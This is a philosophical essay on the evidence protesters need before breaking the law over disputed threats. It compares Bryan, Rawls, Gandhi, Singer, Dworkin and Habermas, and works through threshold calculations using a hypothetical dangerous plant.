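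Bryan argues that the main theories of civil disobedience can't identify this wrong. He thinks Rawls set no meaningful epistemic requirement. Rawls wanted protesters to act on their "sincere and considered opinion", but Bryan reads this as a demand for good faith, which excludes only opportunists.

Rawls restricted civil disobedience to clear injustices, so a protester can't act on a one in ten chance of injustice, or on an estimate that the next study might overturn. In effect, he required her claim to be both very probable and very well supported, though he didn't require her to have checked it. Someone who joined a sit-in against segregation because his friends were going, and who had read nothing about it, would still have been protesting against a clear injustice. So Bryan is right that Rawls hardly regulated how people form their beliefs, but wrong if he means that Rawls's theory makes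 no demands on their evidence.

The restriction would even have ruled out protests against the supposed hoax, since nobody could have shown it to be a clear injustice. But for the same reason, it would also rule out protests by a careful person with good but disputed evidence, whom Bryan wants to distinguish from the hoax protester. If Jubb is right about nearly just societies, the restriction may not have applied to most of the pandemic protests at all.

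Bryan has two objections to Brownlee's account. If the Covid protesters' beliefs were too incoherent or poorly supported to count as convictions, her account implies that they weren't engaged in civil disobedience. This seems strange, since they thought they were and their acts fit most definitions of it. It is more natural to call their acts unjustified civil disobedience. If their beliefs did count as convictions, her account gives them a right to disobey whatever the political situation and however much this burdens others, which Bryan thinks leaves political authority precarious. He traces both problems to her requiring good evidence for a belief to count as a conviction. Protesters also rely on ordinary beliefs about what other people are doing and how institutions work, and expecting them to get those right doesn't insult their conscience.

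The complaint about cost is fair against the right Brownlee defends, but less so against her theory as a whole. Under the conditions in her court report, a protest against an imaginary plot would have no just cause, however sincere the protesters were, though this would fault them for being mistaken rather than careless.

Bryan's own argument starts from the burdens that protesters impose on others. Between September and November 2021, the British environmental group Insulate Britain blocked roads to press the government to cut emissions. The campaign disrupted travel and cost more than £4 million to police. When a legitimate government imposes a burden, it can point to the institutions that authorised it. Protesters act outside those institutions, so they owe the people they burden a separate justification. It must be one that the delayed drivers couldn't reasonably reject, even if it doesn't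 persuade them.

A good cause doesn't guarantee such a justification. Drivers could reasonably complain about protesters who caused far more harm than they needed to, or who put most of the burden on the poorest people, even if the protesters were right about emissions. Bryan thinks drivers could also complain about protesters who hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether their claims were true, because such protesters show too little respect for the people they inconvenience. He thinks Insulate Britain's cause counts in favour of its campaign, but that the group still had to take these steps. A protester can fulfil this duty and still turn out to be wrong, because it concerns how people form and check their beliefs.

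How carefully a protester must check her beliefs depends partly on how much she burdens others. Someone who shuts a plant for weeks owes its workers a good deal of checking, while a sit-in that delays people at a doorway for an hour may not burden them enough to require much. Bryan thinks even the person sitting in the doorway must take some care over her beliefs, because citizens already owe one another that care when they vote or argue in public, and disobedience adds to this duty.

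The steps he has in mind are ordinary. Protesters should check their factual claims against trustworthy media, eyewitnesses or experts, talk to people with different views, and perhaps question officials. They should notice which conclusions their evidence supports, and take seriously what other people report from their own experience. On technical subjects they can't master, they should find experts whom the field respects and trust their guidance, but they shouldn't ignore dissenters within the field, especially when the issue is highly contentious.

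That last piece of advice would help someone who had heard a rumour and never looked for an expert, but in the case of the plant it doesn't settle what the sitter should conclude when respected experts contradict each other. She can't fairly pick the camp that agrees with her and call that trusting the experts. She can defend, at most, the claim that the danger is a real possibility that competent people take seriously.

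### When less checking is enough

Bryan allows that some protesters can't do all this, and that the duty weakens, and sometimes disappears, under oppression. In Hong Kong, the police have raided independent news organisations and arrested journalists, and many outlets have closed. Someone there who wants to check a claim about the government may have no reliable source. Oppressors can also prevent people from learning how to check, as some American states did before the Civil War by banning anyone from teaching Black people to read. If a protester in such conditions is resisting a severe injustice, her fellow citizens can't reasonably complain that she didn't investigate first.

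Urgency weakens the duty too, but never removes it. People may have only days to prevent an unjust war, and they can't spend those days on research. But urgency doesn't excuse someone protesting a supposedly stolen election for not knowing how the count works, because she could have learned that months earlier. Bryan thinks Snowden, who understood the surveillance programmes very well, had an excuse for not discussing his plans widely, because doing so would have risked detection.

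Climate protesters often say that governments must act now. Bryan doesn't think this urgency reduces most protesters' duty to check their claims, because they have had years to do so. An exception might be a protest about a recent, specific development that needed further investigation. This distinction seems right but is easy to miss, because "there is no time to lose" can mean that society must act soon or that the speaker has no time to check the evidence, and the sitter at the plant can claim only the first.

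Where other sources are missing, Bryan points to personal experience. Someone the police have attacked needs no outside confirmation before protesting. Such evidence can matter a great deal to people whom newspapers and officials ignore, but it is little use for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Nobody has experienced an explosion at the plant, so both sides have to rely on models, comparisons with other plants and expert opinion.

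Protesters can also share the work. If a group has elected delegates or regular votes, a few members can study the evidence while the rest monitor them, and Bryan would count the group as having done its duty. The other members still keep some responsibility and must be ready to challenge the group's decision or leave. In a loose movement without such procedures, each participant has to do more herself. Bryan doesn't settle whether every participant must have met the duty for a protest to be justified, or whether a careful person should refuse to join careless ones.

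Sharing the work makes the duty more realistic for technical threats, since few people could read both camps' engineering studies alone. But people who are already alarmed tend to choose researchers who share their alarm, and Bryan accepts that groups sometimes reason worse than individuals. A group at the plant could guard against this by asking one member to argue the owners' case as well as she can, and by letting an engineer who disagrees with the group read the result.

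Bryan considers the objection that this duty unfairly asks for research from protesters who already risk arrest and public hostility, often in societies that treat them unjustly. He answers that the steps only have to be reasonable for the person concerned, that they require little even of people in good conditions, and that accurate beliefs usually help a movement anyway. He adds that disadvantaged people are also among those harmed by careless protests. His answer is mostly convincing, although checking a claim about a complicated industrial process takes much more work than checking whether a pandemic exists.

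The other objection is that even irresponsible protests can start a useful public discussion, so a duty to check might keep citizens in a democracy from hearing views they need to hear. Bryan replies that the duty excludes only claims that have had almost no scrutiny, and he doubts that public debate loses much without them. Protesters can still be wrong or hold unpopular views, as long as they do some checking first.

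### Careful and wrong, careless and right

We can call the careful but mistaken protester Ruth and suppose that she spent a month reading. Colin, who has read nothing, sits in at another disputed plant because a stranger told him it was certain to explode, and he happens to be right. Both live in a liberal democracy, which we can suppose is nearly just, as Rawls's theory assumes.

| Theory | Ruth, careful and wrong | Colin, careless and right |
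|---|---|---|
| Lefkowitz | Has a right to protest | Probably has no right, since his belief isn't reasonable |
| Brownlee | Has a right, but no just cause on the facts | Has a just cause, and a right if his belief passes her minimal tests |
| Raz | Has no right, and her cause lacks merit on the facts | Has no right, but the merits of his cause may justify him |
| Rawls | Lacks justification | Lacks justification, since the danger isn't clear |
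| Bryan | Has met her duty to check, though her mistake still counts against the protest | Has wronged the people he delayed, unless something outweighs his carelessness |

Ruth's month of reading doesn't count in her favour under Raz's or Rawls's theory. This is less surprising if we take both theories to describe what is permitted given the facts. If Raz's "merits" meant merits on the available evidence, Ruth would have a much stronger case, because a one in ten chance of thousands of deaths is a serious reason to protest. Rawls's theory is harder to adapt in her favour, because the evidence about her plant is divided and so doesn't show a clear injustice on either interpretation.

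Colin's case is the better test of Bryan's duty because Colin's carelessness appears to have done no harm. The workers would hardly complain about losing an hour if his sit-in led to an inspection that saved their lives, but he would have delayed them just as readily if the stranger had made the story up. A drunk driver who gets everyone home safely has still treated his passengers badly, and Colin's fault seems to be of the same kind, though far smaller. Lazar's point about security also applies, because Colin avoided burdening people for nothing only by luck.

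None of these theories gives a probability at which protest becomes permissible. Bryan's duty can't supply one, since someone could check carefully and conclude that the chance of disaster was one in a million. The duty does affect which claims a protester may make, because it requires her to reduce the risk that the claims for which she breaks the law are mistaken. By her own estimate, Ruth has a 90% chance of being wrong if her placard says that the plant will kill thousands, but she can be confident that she is right if it says that competent engineers fear a disaster and that the owners should let independent inspectors in, even though the plant is safe.

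The second placard might also bring her closer to Rawls's standard. People who disagree about the size of a danger could still agree that it is unjust to expose a whole region to it without an independent inspection. But a more cautious claim can't justify as much disruption. The plant's workers could reasonably be expected to accept an hour's delay for an inspection, but could still object to losing weeks of wages for it.

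## Does nonviolence lower the bar?

A protester can't always avoid being wrong about a threat, but she has some control over who is harmed if she is. The Indian independence leader Mohandas Gandhi based part of his case for nonviolence on this in *Hind Swaraj* (1909). If he was right, a protester who stages a sit-in may be justified in acting on weaker evidence than one who attacks, because her mistakes do less harm to other people.

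### Gandhi's argument from fallibility

*Hind Swaraj* is a dialogue between a reader who wants to drive the English out of India by force and an editor who gives Gandhi's views. The editor contrasts using violence to force the government to repeal a bad law with disobeying the law and accepting the penalty. He says that people have often done things that turned out to be wrong, and that nobody is absolutely in the right just because he thinks so. But someone who disobeys and accepts the penalty "does not make others suffer for his mistakes", even if his cause is unjust.

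Gandhi thought that if a man judges, after deliberation, that an act is wrong, he should refuse to do it and take the consequences. The man's fallibility limits what he may do to other people based on that judgement, but Gandhi didn't conclude that people should hold their convictions less firmly.

In 1920 Gandhi put the argument differently to the Hunter Committee, which was investigating the previous year's unrest in Punjab and elsewhere. *Political and National Life and Affairs*, a collection of his writings, reprints his statement and some of the questions that followed. By then he called his method satyagraha, or holding on to truth. He said it excluded violence against an opponent because what one person takes for truth may look like error to another. Sir Chimanlal Setalvad, a committee member, asked who would determine the truth. Gandhi said each individual would. Setalvad suggested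 this would cause confusion, and Gandhi replied that this was why nonviolence was "a necessary corollary".

This second version relies on disagreement, so it applies even to people who have no doubts. Suppose the plant makes a drug, and some people believe, as sincerely as the attacker does, that closing it would kill patients. If he may break an operator's arm to stop the process, it is hard to see why they may not break his arm to keep it running. Gandhi wrote in 1909 that if we may use force on our opponent, he may do the same to us, and we will never agree. If both groups hold sit-ins instead, they get in each other's way but injure nobody.

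Gandhi didn't think nonviolence made every protest acceptable. In a 1926 article about Indians in South Africa, he wrote that they must first try every diplomatic remedy and should demand only a minimum that "would commend itself to any reasonable and impartial judge". The sitter might meet that standard if she asked for an independent inspection, but probably not if she asked the owners to close the plant for good on a one-in-ten chance.

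The claim that only the protester suffers also fits some kinds of lawbreaking better than others. Gandhi's main example was a man who refuses to obey a law that applies to him. Indians in the Transvaal, for instance, refused to register with the authorities as the Asiatic Act of 1907 required. If they were wrong to refuse, they went to prison and hardly anyone else lost anything. The sitter, by contrast, breaks the law by getting in other people's way, and her arrest does not reduce what the workers lose. Gandhi's claim is therefore only roughly true of her, and it is false of the blockader, whose mistake would cost the workers weeks of wages.

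### Mistakes that can be undone

Gandhi wrote in a 1917 letter that a killer who realizes he was in the wrong will be sorry forever. More importantly, his victim will still be dead. By contrast, blockaders who discover they were mistaken can end the blockade.

Suppose the blockade costs the workers £50,000 a week and the group plans to keep it up for ten weeks. If independent tests show after two weeks that the plant is safe, and the group leaves, its mistake has cost the workers £100,000 instead of £500,000. So we should expect a mistaken blockade to do harm only until the mistake is discovered. An attacker does all his harm at once, so later evidence can't reduce it.

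This matters most when a single new study could overturn the estimate, because people then have good reason to choose an act they can stop. So nonviolence can lower the bar by letting people act on a less well-supported estimate, as well as on a lower probability.

But the blockaders get this advantage only if they would accept the tests. If they would dismiss any reassuring result as a cover-up, they will stay for all ten weeks, and their mistake will cost the full £500,000. Someone who says her protest does little harm because she can call it off should be able to say what would make her do so.

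The possibility of compensation is a weaker reason for leniency than it first appears. Money can make up for lost wages but not for a lost life, yet workers who lose wages to a blockade may never be repaid. A group that raised a fund for the workers before starting the blockade would have a much better claim to be imposing a small cost.

Some nonviolent acts do harm that is harder to reverse than some violent injuries. A broken arm usually heals, and courts award damages for it, while a traffic jam caused by protesters can keep someone from reaching her mother before she dies. Reversibility distinguishes killing from most other acts much more clearly than it distinguishes sit-ins from minor injuries.

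Protesters sometimes make the reverse argument, that society can recover from a mistaken delay but not from a disaster. This may well be true, but the comparison of expected harms already accounts for how bad the disaster would be. The argument also assumes that delay is harmless, when it could harm patients waiting for the plant's drug.

### A cheap act still has to work

The threshold formula for force also applies to sit-ins. The probability that the threat is real must exceed *H* / (*H* + *B*), where *H* is the harm done if the threat is unreal and *B* is the expected harm averted if it is real. *H* and *B* can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

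| Act | *H* | *B* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Sit-in that averts as much harm as the force | 0.1 | 10 | about 1% |
| Sit-in that averts a hundredth as much | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Sit-in that averts a thousandth as much | 0.1 | 0.01 | about 91% |

Doing less harm lowers the bar only if the protest has a real chance of working. People who say that protest needs less evidence tend to have the second row in mind. There, the sit-in does a hundredth of the harm, so the threshold falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent, assuming that sitting in a doorway is as likely to prevent the disaster as force is. If the sit-in averts only a hundredth as much harm as force does, the threshold goes back to 50 per cent. If it averts even less, the sitter needs a higher probability than the person using force.

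The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so we can also work out how effective a protest needs to be. If someone puts the chance of disaster at one in ten, *B* has to be more than nine times *H*.

That may not be hard to achieve when thousands of lives are at stake. Suppose the sitter delays 200 workers by an hour each, and an accident would kill 8,000 people. Someone with forty years to live has about 350,000 hours left, so if we count each hour of delay as an hour of life lost, which surely overstates the harm, the delay is equivalent to roughly 0.0006 deaths. If the sit-in has a 1 in 100,000 chance of prompting an inspection that prevents the accident, it averts 0.08 deaths on average, and the threshold is below 1 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it averts 0.0008 deaths on average, and the threshold is about 42 per cent. The sitter's estimate of one in ten exceeds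 the threshold only in the first case.

I doubt that anyone could tell those two cases apart in advance.

An inflated death toll makes this worse, as it did for the guard aiming at a suspect, because it can justify a sit-in that will almost certainly achieve nothing. That is less alarming than a shooting, since a person's claim against losing an hour is weaker than his claim against being shot. Still, the protester needs some reason to think that her sit-in will help more than a letter or a lawful picket would, and that it won't turn the public against her cause.

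Gandhi rejected this kind of calculation. In the 1917 letter, he wrote that a man who begins satyagraha only after weighing the chances of victory may be a shrewd politician but is no satyagrahi. If a protest burdens only the protester, the formula doesn't require weighing those chances either, because *H* is zero and any positive *B* is enough. Hunger strikes, including those that protesters have held against AI companies, come closest to this case. But even they can put pressure on other people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gandhi considered hunger strikes coercive and violent, unlike fasts meant to exert moral pressure. When a protest burdens other people, the protester has a duty to them to consider whether it will work.

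### When bystanders pay

Insulate Britain's road blocks in 2021 were very different from Gandhi's picture of a protester who suffers alone. The drivers had no special responsibility for the government's emissions policy, and the public paid for the policing. If a road block delays 20,000 drivers by half an hour, they lose 10,000 hours in total, fifty times what the plant's workers lose because of the sitter. Some philosophers deny that many small delays can add up to something as serious as a death. But if one of the vehicles is an ambulance, the delay may seriously harm a single person.

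Raz used a similar example to question the importance of nonviolence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that a lawful strike by ambulance workers may do much more harm than minor vandalism. Patients may die even though the strikers attack nobody. So a nonviolent act, even a legal one, may do serious harm if the people doing it are mistaken.

One reply is that violence aims at harm, while a strike or a road block causes it only as a side effect. That may make violence harder to justify, but a protester who can foresee the side effects still has to include them in *H*. A better reply is that protesters can often reduce these effects, for example by leaving a lane open for ambulances. Bryan holds that dissenters should do as little harm as is compatible with a reasonable chance of success. His duty to check also grows with the burden, so a group that blocks a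 main road has to do more checking than one that blocks a doorway.

It is less clear how to treat harm that other people inflict in response to nonviolent protest. In April 1919, Indians stopped work and fasted in protest against the Rowlatt Act, which allowed the police to make arbitrary arrests. Within days the authorities had fired on unarmed people in Amritsar and Lahore, and there were murders and arson in Amritsar. Sir Michael O'Dwyer, who governed Punjab, blamed the organisers' "so-called passive resistance", and said that if enforcing the law led to bloodshed, those who made others break it would be responsible. A report for the Indian National Congress, which *The Collected Works of Mahatma Gandhi* attributes to Gandhi, accused O'Dwyer himself of misleading people and appealing to their passions. When Setalvad pointed out that violence had occurred although Gandhi had told people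 to refrain from it, Gandhi answered that people who had used violence for years found it difficult to stop.

O'Dwyer was wrong to shift all the responsibility onto the organisers, since those who shoot or burn are responsible for what they do. But organisers who can see that a protest will probably end in deaths have a reason to call it off, even if others would be to blame for the deaths. That reason can't always be decisive, because a government could then make any protest wrong by threatening to shoot the protesters. It seems fair to give less weight to harm that would come from other people's wrongdoing, but not to ignore it.

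### Who may fairly be asked to pay?

The formula adds up costs without accounting for who bears them. Lai and Lim (2023), in *Environmental activism and the fairness of costs argument for uncivil disobedience*, note that social movements often impose substantial costs on people against their will. They examine the idea that this can be justified because it is fair for everyone to share the burdens of tackling injustice. On this view, a delayed driver is a little like a taxpayer, in that he can owe a share of those burdens even if he has done nothing wrong.

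A disputed threat makes this argument harder to use. If the plant is harmless, there may be no injustice to tackle and no burden to share. The sitter could reply that people can also owe a share of the burden of finding out. Office workers accept having to leave the building for a fire drill, even though there is no fire. A one in ten chance of thousands of deaths seems to justify asking for at least that much. But someone with authority over the building decides when and how often to hold drills, whereas any number of groups could block the same road over different threats. The argument works much better for an occasional hour's delay than for weeks of lost wages.

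Lai and Lim also argue that some uncivil disobedience is fairer than civil disobedience that burdens the public at large. Sabotage aimed at a polluting company burdens the company, which profits from the pollution, rather than whoever happens to be driving when activists block a road. If the activists are right about the pollution, burdening the company does seem fairer.

Protesters who target a company because they believe it endangers people have singled out an innocent party if they are wrong. They need evidence that the company is dangerous, but informed people disagree about whether it is. Protesters who block a road don't need evidence that the drivers are to blame, because they aren't accusing the drivers of anything. Better targeting can therefore distribute the burden of a protest more fairly while also requiring more evidence.

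There may be a middle course, in which protesters have a reason to direct a mild protest at the plant's owners but aren't entitled to treat them as proven killers. The owners profit from exposing the region to a risk that competent specialists take seriously, and they can test it more easily than anyone else. It is therefore reasonable to ask them, rather than passing drivers, to pay for an inspection, even if the plant turns out to be safe.

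Lim (2023) notes in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance* that philosophers have paid comparatively little attention to who may be a target, and that people often leave the choice to activists as a matter of strategy. When the threat is disputed, the choice can't be only strategic, because it affects how much evidence the activists need.

### Uncivil acts and damage to property

The philosopher Candice Delmas and others use "uncivil disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that is covert, violent, evasive or offensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists graffiti, leaks, sabotage and riots as examples, and says that each form needs its own assessment. An act can be uncivil because it is rude or secret, so we can infer little from the label about how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who paints a warning on the plant's wall at night has acted uncivilly, but she may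 do less harm to other people than a civil road block would.

In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, Lai argues that anyone who accepts that civil disobedience is sometimes justified must accept the same of some uncivil disobedience. He rejects the reply that nonviolence, together with features such as publicity, gives civil disobedience a special status. His conclusion fits the comparison of how much harm each kind of error does. Nonviolent acts usually need less evidence because they tend to do less harm, leave more room to correct mistakes and don't treat anyone as having lost the right not to be injured. The lower standard of evidence can therefore apply to an uncivil act that shares these advantages, but not to a nonviolent act that lacks them.

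Property damage is the hardest case to classify as violent or nonviolent. Many people count it as violence, either because they see property as an extension of its owner or because they expect damage to lead to attacks on people. Some writers think minor damage can be nonviolent if it clearly relates to the protest's message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Delmas puts property damage in a separate category, neither violent nor nonviolent.

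Her approach makes the most sense here because the harm from property damage varies so widely. The company can clean a painted wall in a day. It can replace a wrecked machine and be compensated by an insurer or a court, although the loss may be far larger than any a sit-in would cause. A fire that closes the business and puts 500 people out of work may do more harm than a broken arm. In general, a person who damages property needs stronger evidence than someone at a sit-in and weaker evidence than someone who means to injure or kill, but the standard for property damage overlaps considerably with both of the others.

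Sabotage can also risk more than the value of the property it damages. If the plant's process really is dangerous, interfering with the machinery might cause the accident the saboteur fears. The stronger her evidence of the danger, the more seriously she has to take that possibility.

She may also frighten someone into using force. John Locke argued that we may kill a thief who has hurt nobody, because someone who would take away our liberty might go on to take everything else. Few people today would go that far, but a guard who meets an intruder at night still has to guess what she intends. On Bolinger's account of signals, breaking in might help entitle him to assume she means harm, but sitting in a doorway with a placard would not.

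## Do openness and persuasion lower the bar?

The protester sitting in the plant's doorway can't close the plant. She uses her placard to ask the owners to let independent inspectors in, and she gives the police her name, so anyone who thinks she is wrong can find her and tell her. If the owners, the government and the voters look into her claim and reject it, the plant keeps running. The attacker doesn't ask anyone, so if he succeeds, the process stops because he thought it was dangerous, whether or not anyone agrees with him.

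This suggests a reason for leniency toward sit-ins apart from how little harm they do. Protesters have to convince other people before much happens, whereas an attacker can act on his belief without convincing anyone else.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose there are 1,000 plants like this one, and 100 of them are dangerous. Attackers who forced them all to close would shut 100 dangerous plants and 900 safe ones. Now suppose that sitters persuade the government to inspect every plant, and the inspectors close 90 of the 100 dangerous plants and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 safe ones. Both groups had the same evidence, but two thirds of the closures the sitters brought about were correct, compared with a tenth of the attackers'.

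More generally, let *p* be the probability that a plant is dangerous, *t* the chance that an appeal closes it if it is dangerous, and *f* the chance that an appeal closes it if it is safe. The probability that a closed plant was dangerous is then

*p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

If *t* and *f* are equal, they cancel out and leave *p*, which is what the protester started with. So an appeal improves on her own judgement only if her audience is more likely to act when she is right than when she is wrong.

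| Who decides | Dangerous plants closed, of 100 | Safe plants closed, of 900 | Closures that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Careful inspectors | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| A government that panics | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| A government that rarely listens | 5 | 9 | 36% |

The third row shows why a protester can't disclaim responsibility just because somebody else made the decision. A man who shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre also leaves the audience to decide what to do. The fourth row shows why people lose patience with appeals. The government makes few mistakes but leaves 95 dangerous plants running.

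### Asking the majority to think again

The philosopher Peter Singer defended disobedience as a plea for reconsideration in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), part of which Bedau (1991) reprinted in *Civil Disobedience in Focus*. A majority may have decided without realising that anything important was at stake, or foreseeing the suffering its decision would cause. Singer thinks disobedience can prod the majority into looking again, and that this isn't coercion.

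Singer also thinks this kind of disobedience can make up for a weakness of voting, which counts a mild preference the same as a desperate one. By breaking the law and accepting punishment, a minority can show how much an issue matters to it. The inconvenience it causes also tests how much the majority cares. If a little inconvenience changes the majority's mind, the majority probably never cared much, but if the majority puts up with it, the minority has to assume that the majority does care. Once it is clear that the majority won't reconsider, he says, this kind of disobedience must stop.

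The point about intensity doesn't apply well to a disputed threat. An explosion at the plant would kill its supporters too, so they already understand how strongly the sitter wants to avoid one. They disagree with her about how likely it is, and her willingness to go to jail is much stronger evidence of her sincerity than of flaws in the safeguards. Singer's other point applies better, because many voters may have accepted the plant without knowing that competent engineers were worried about it.

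Singer's rule about stopping matters here because it separates people who want a decision reconsidered from people who will keep going until they get the answer they want. The rule is hard to apply, though, since majorities seldom say when they have finished reconsidering. Singer suggests a referendum as one way to find out. A new study might give the person sitting in a good reason to ask again.

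In *Civil Disobedience and Deliberative Democracy* (2013), the political theorist William Smith defends disobedience as a response to what he calls deliberative inertia, in which prejudice, powerful interests or the habits of the media keep a serious argument from getting a hearing. Disobedience can force the argument onto the agenda while leaving the public to judge it. Velasco (2016) similarly sees disobedience as a nonviolent way to bring discontent into democratic politics when official channels are in practice closed to most citizens.

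Smith's argument changes what the protester needs evidence about. She has to show that people have neglected an argument, which may be quite easy even if the argument points to only a small chance of disaster. But people who are sure they are right find it very easy to believe that nobody has listened to them, and an argument that lost after a full hearing wasn't held back by inertia. If the regulator has published a point-by-point reply to the worried engineers, the protester should be able to say what the reply got wrong.

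In the table's terms, Smith's protester faces the government that rarely listens, and she wants to raise *t*. Whether she also raises *f* depends on how she protests. A protest that gets people to read the studies should help them tell dangerous plants from safe ones, but one that only frightens them may get both kinds closed.

### Russell and the official experts

Protests against nuclear weapons are a good test of these arguments because informed people disagreed about that threat too. In October 1960 the philosopher Bertrand Russell resigned as president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament to lead the Committee of 100, a group willing to break the law. McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* dates the group's first demonstration to 18 February 1961. The day before, the New Statesman published Russell's article *Civil disobedience*, which gave his reasons.

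Russell called this kind of disobedience "a means of propaganda". He argued that citizens are too busy to study difficult questions thoroughly, so they rely on whatever information is easy to get. The authorities can make sure this information is misleading, and too often they do. By "the authorities" he meant politicians, their technical advisers, the popular press, broadcasters and, in the last resort, the police. The press was getting used to lawful marches, so the campaigners needed to do something it was sure to report.

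He referred his readers to other experts rather than telling them to distrust experts in general. These were a committee that Ohio State University had appointed to study accidental war and the scientists who wrote for the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. He quoted the American defence specialist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought thermonuclear war more likely than not, and the scientist and novelist Sir Charles Snow, who called it a "certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years.

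In the ten years after Snow's forecast, no country used a nuclear weapon in war, and no weapon exploded by accident with a nuclear yield. That doesn't show the danger was small, since even an event with a fifty percent chance fails to happen half the time, but Snow was wrong to call disaster certain. Someone who had broken the law because of his forecast would have been relying on a respected expert who claimed far more than anyone could know.

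Russell had some reason to discount official reassurances. The Prime Minister had said that Britain and the United States would consult each other before anyone fired a Polaris missile, and the American government had denied it. A protester can fairly count a contradiction like that against later assurances from the same source.

Russell's other argument against the Prime Minister is weaker. Radar operators had mistaken flights of geese, and at least once the moon, for Russian missiles, yet the Prime Minister had announced that there would be no war by accident. Russell concluded that the Prime Minister was either ignorant of things he had a duty to know or guilty of luring mankind to extinction. But the Prime Minister might have known about the false alarms and been reassured that none had led to war. That wouldn't have justified certainty, but he could have concluded from it that the risk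 was low without being stupid or wicked. If Russell blamed every disagreement on ignorance or dishonesty, he couldn't learn anything from the people who disagreed with him.

The debate was also somewhat more open than he suggested. He complained that a newspaper had refused to print his letter defending unilateral disarmament, but the New Statesman gave him space to explain his assumptions and tactics even though it rejected both. One weekly could hardly make up for the mass-circulation papers, so he may have been right about inertia on the whole.

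The article also argues for disobedience as a way to force the government to change its policy, rather than to inform people. If everyone who disapproved of the policy joined in, Russell wrote, they could make it impossible and "compel the so-called statesmen" to give way. In a declaration reprinted in Hansard (1961), he and other signatories asked scientists to refuse to work on nuclear weapons and people from all walks of life to take direct action to halt their production. When a court sentenced him that September, he said that he and his colleagues had turned to disobedience "only step by step and with great reluctance", according to The Texas Observer's *Some Required Reading* (1961).

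So the same campaign asked the public to look at the evidence and also tried to stop the weapons whatever the public concluded. If Snow's forecast was exaggerated, voters had a chance to find that out before acting on the campaign's appeal, but nobody would have had that chance if a determined minority had succeeded in stopping the weapons.

### Persuading the majority or raising its costs

Dworkin built a theory around this difference in "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest", a paper he gave at a 1983 conference of the German Social Democratic Party in Bonn. NATO was about to station new American missiles in West Germany, and protesters were trying to stop it. Dworkin wanted a "working theory" that would judge disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it, not by whether the conviction was correct. People who disagreed about the missiles could then still agree about when protesters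 could justifiably break the law.

He began by distinguishing three kinds of conviction behind civil disobedience. Disobedience is based on integrity when the law orders someone to do what her conscience forbids, as when the United States required Northerners to help return people who had escaped from slavery. It is based on justice when people think the majority is oppressing a minority, as in the civil rights movement. It is based on policy when people think the majority has chosen something foolish or dangerous for everyone, including the majority itself. He put the missile protests mostly in this last group.

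He then distinguished two strategies. Protesters who use a persuasive strategy hope to make the majority listen to their arguments and change its mind. Those who use a nonpersuasive strategy hope to make a policy so expensive or troublesome that the majority abandons it, even though it still thinks the policy is right.

Persuasion does little damage to majority rule, because the majority still decides. Making a policy harder for the majority to continue does more damage, but Dworkin thought it could sometimes be defended in a dispute about justice, because most people accept that majorities have no right to oppress minorities. Protesters in a dispute about policy have no such defence, because majority rule is supposed to settle what would be best for everyone. A protester who forces the majority to back down is claiming that her view of the common interest should count for more than the majority's.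 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dworkin among the writers behind the charge that such pressure is a kind of political "blackmail".

That left persuasion as the missile protesters' best defence, but Dworkin doubted that too. Whether new missiles make war more or less likely is a complicated question, and he didn't expect illegal acts to help the public think about it clearly. He concluded that disobedience over such an issue was very difficult to justify, whatever one thought of nuclear deterrence. Richard Norman (1986), in a reply also called *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, welcomed Dworkin's attempt at a working theory, because philosophers usually say only that disobedience may be justified if the issue is serious enough and other methods have failed. But Norman rejected Dworkin's conclusion and took up his challenge to show how such a theory could accept the protests.

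One could resist the conclusion by denying that the dispute was only about policy. A nuclear war in Europe would have killed children and people in other countries, none of whom had a vote in West Germany. That complaint is about justice, and it can be made without showing that the disaster is likely. But the risk must still be real, so the factual dispute remains.

Dworkin objected to raising the price on democratic grounds, but there is also an objection about evidence. A road block costs the government the same amount whether or not the missiles are dangerous. If the government gives way because it can't afford the policing, *t* and *f* are roughly equal, and the decision is no more likely to be correct than the protesters' original belief. They aren't exactly equal, since a government that half suspects the protesters are right will probably give way sooner. Even so, a large group with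 a false belief can win where a small group with a true one would lose. People who win this way have imposed their judgement on everyone else, so their evidence has to be good enough to justify the whole policy change, not just a few hours of disrupted traffic.

Some philosophers think there is nothing unusual about putting pressure on opponents. On Andrew Sabl's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, disobedience works by imposing burdens on adversaries without undermining the state's basic functions. Lawful strikes and boycotts do much the same. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks coercion has no place in democratic politics, but it doesn't answer the objection about evidence, because a boycott over an imaginary danger can also ruin an innocent company.

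Dworkin's argument also weakens when the target is a private company. The missile protesters wanted to reverse an elected government's decision. The plant's owners are permitted to run it but, we can suppose, not required to, so they could close it without overruling any voter. Pressuring them is therefore less of an affront to the majority, though closing the plant could still hurt the workers and customers who depend on it.

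### Decisions that can't be undone

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more sympathetic to the missile protesters. He argued (1985) that how a state treats civil disobedience is a test of its political maturity, and that a confident democracy regards such disobedience as "a normalized—because necessary—component of its political culture" (quoted in Thomassen).

Part of Habermas's argument was that irreversible decisions strain majority rule, and that protesters could point this out by breaking the law. People who lose a vote can accept the result partly because they may win the next one and reverse it, as they could with a bad tax. They lose that reason when the result can't be reversed, as with a nuclear war.

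Yet he didn't think protesters could take over the decision. He thought civil disobedience had to be a "symbolic" appeal to "the capacity for reason and sense of justice of the majority". Protesters can be wrong, and not everyone dismissed as a crank by their contemporaries is later proved right.

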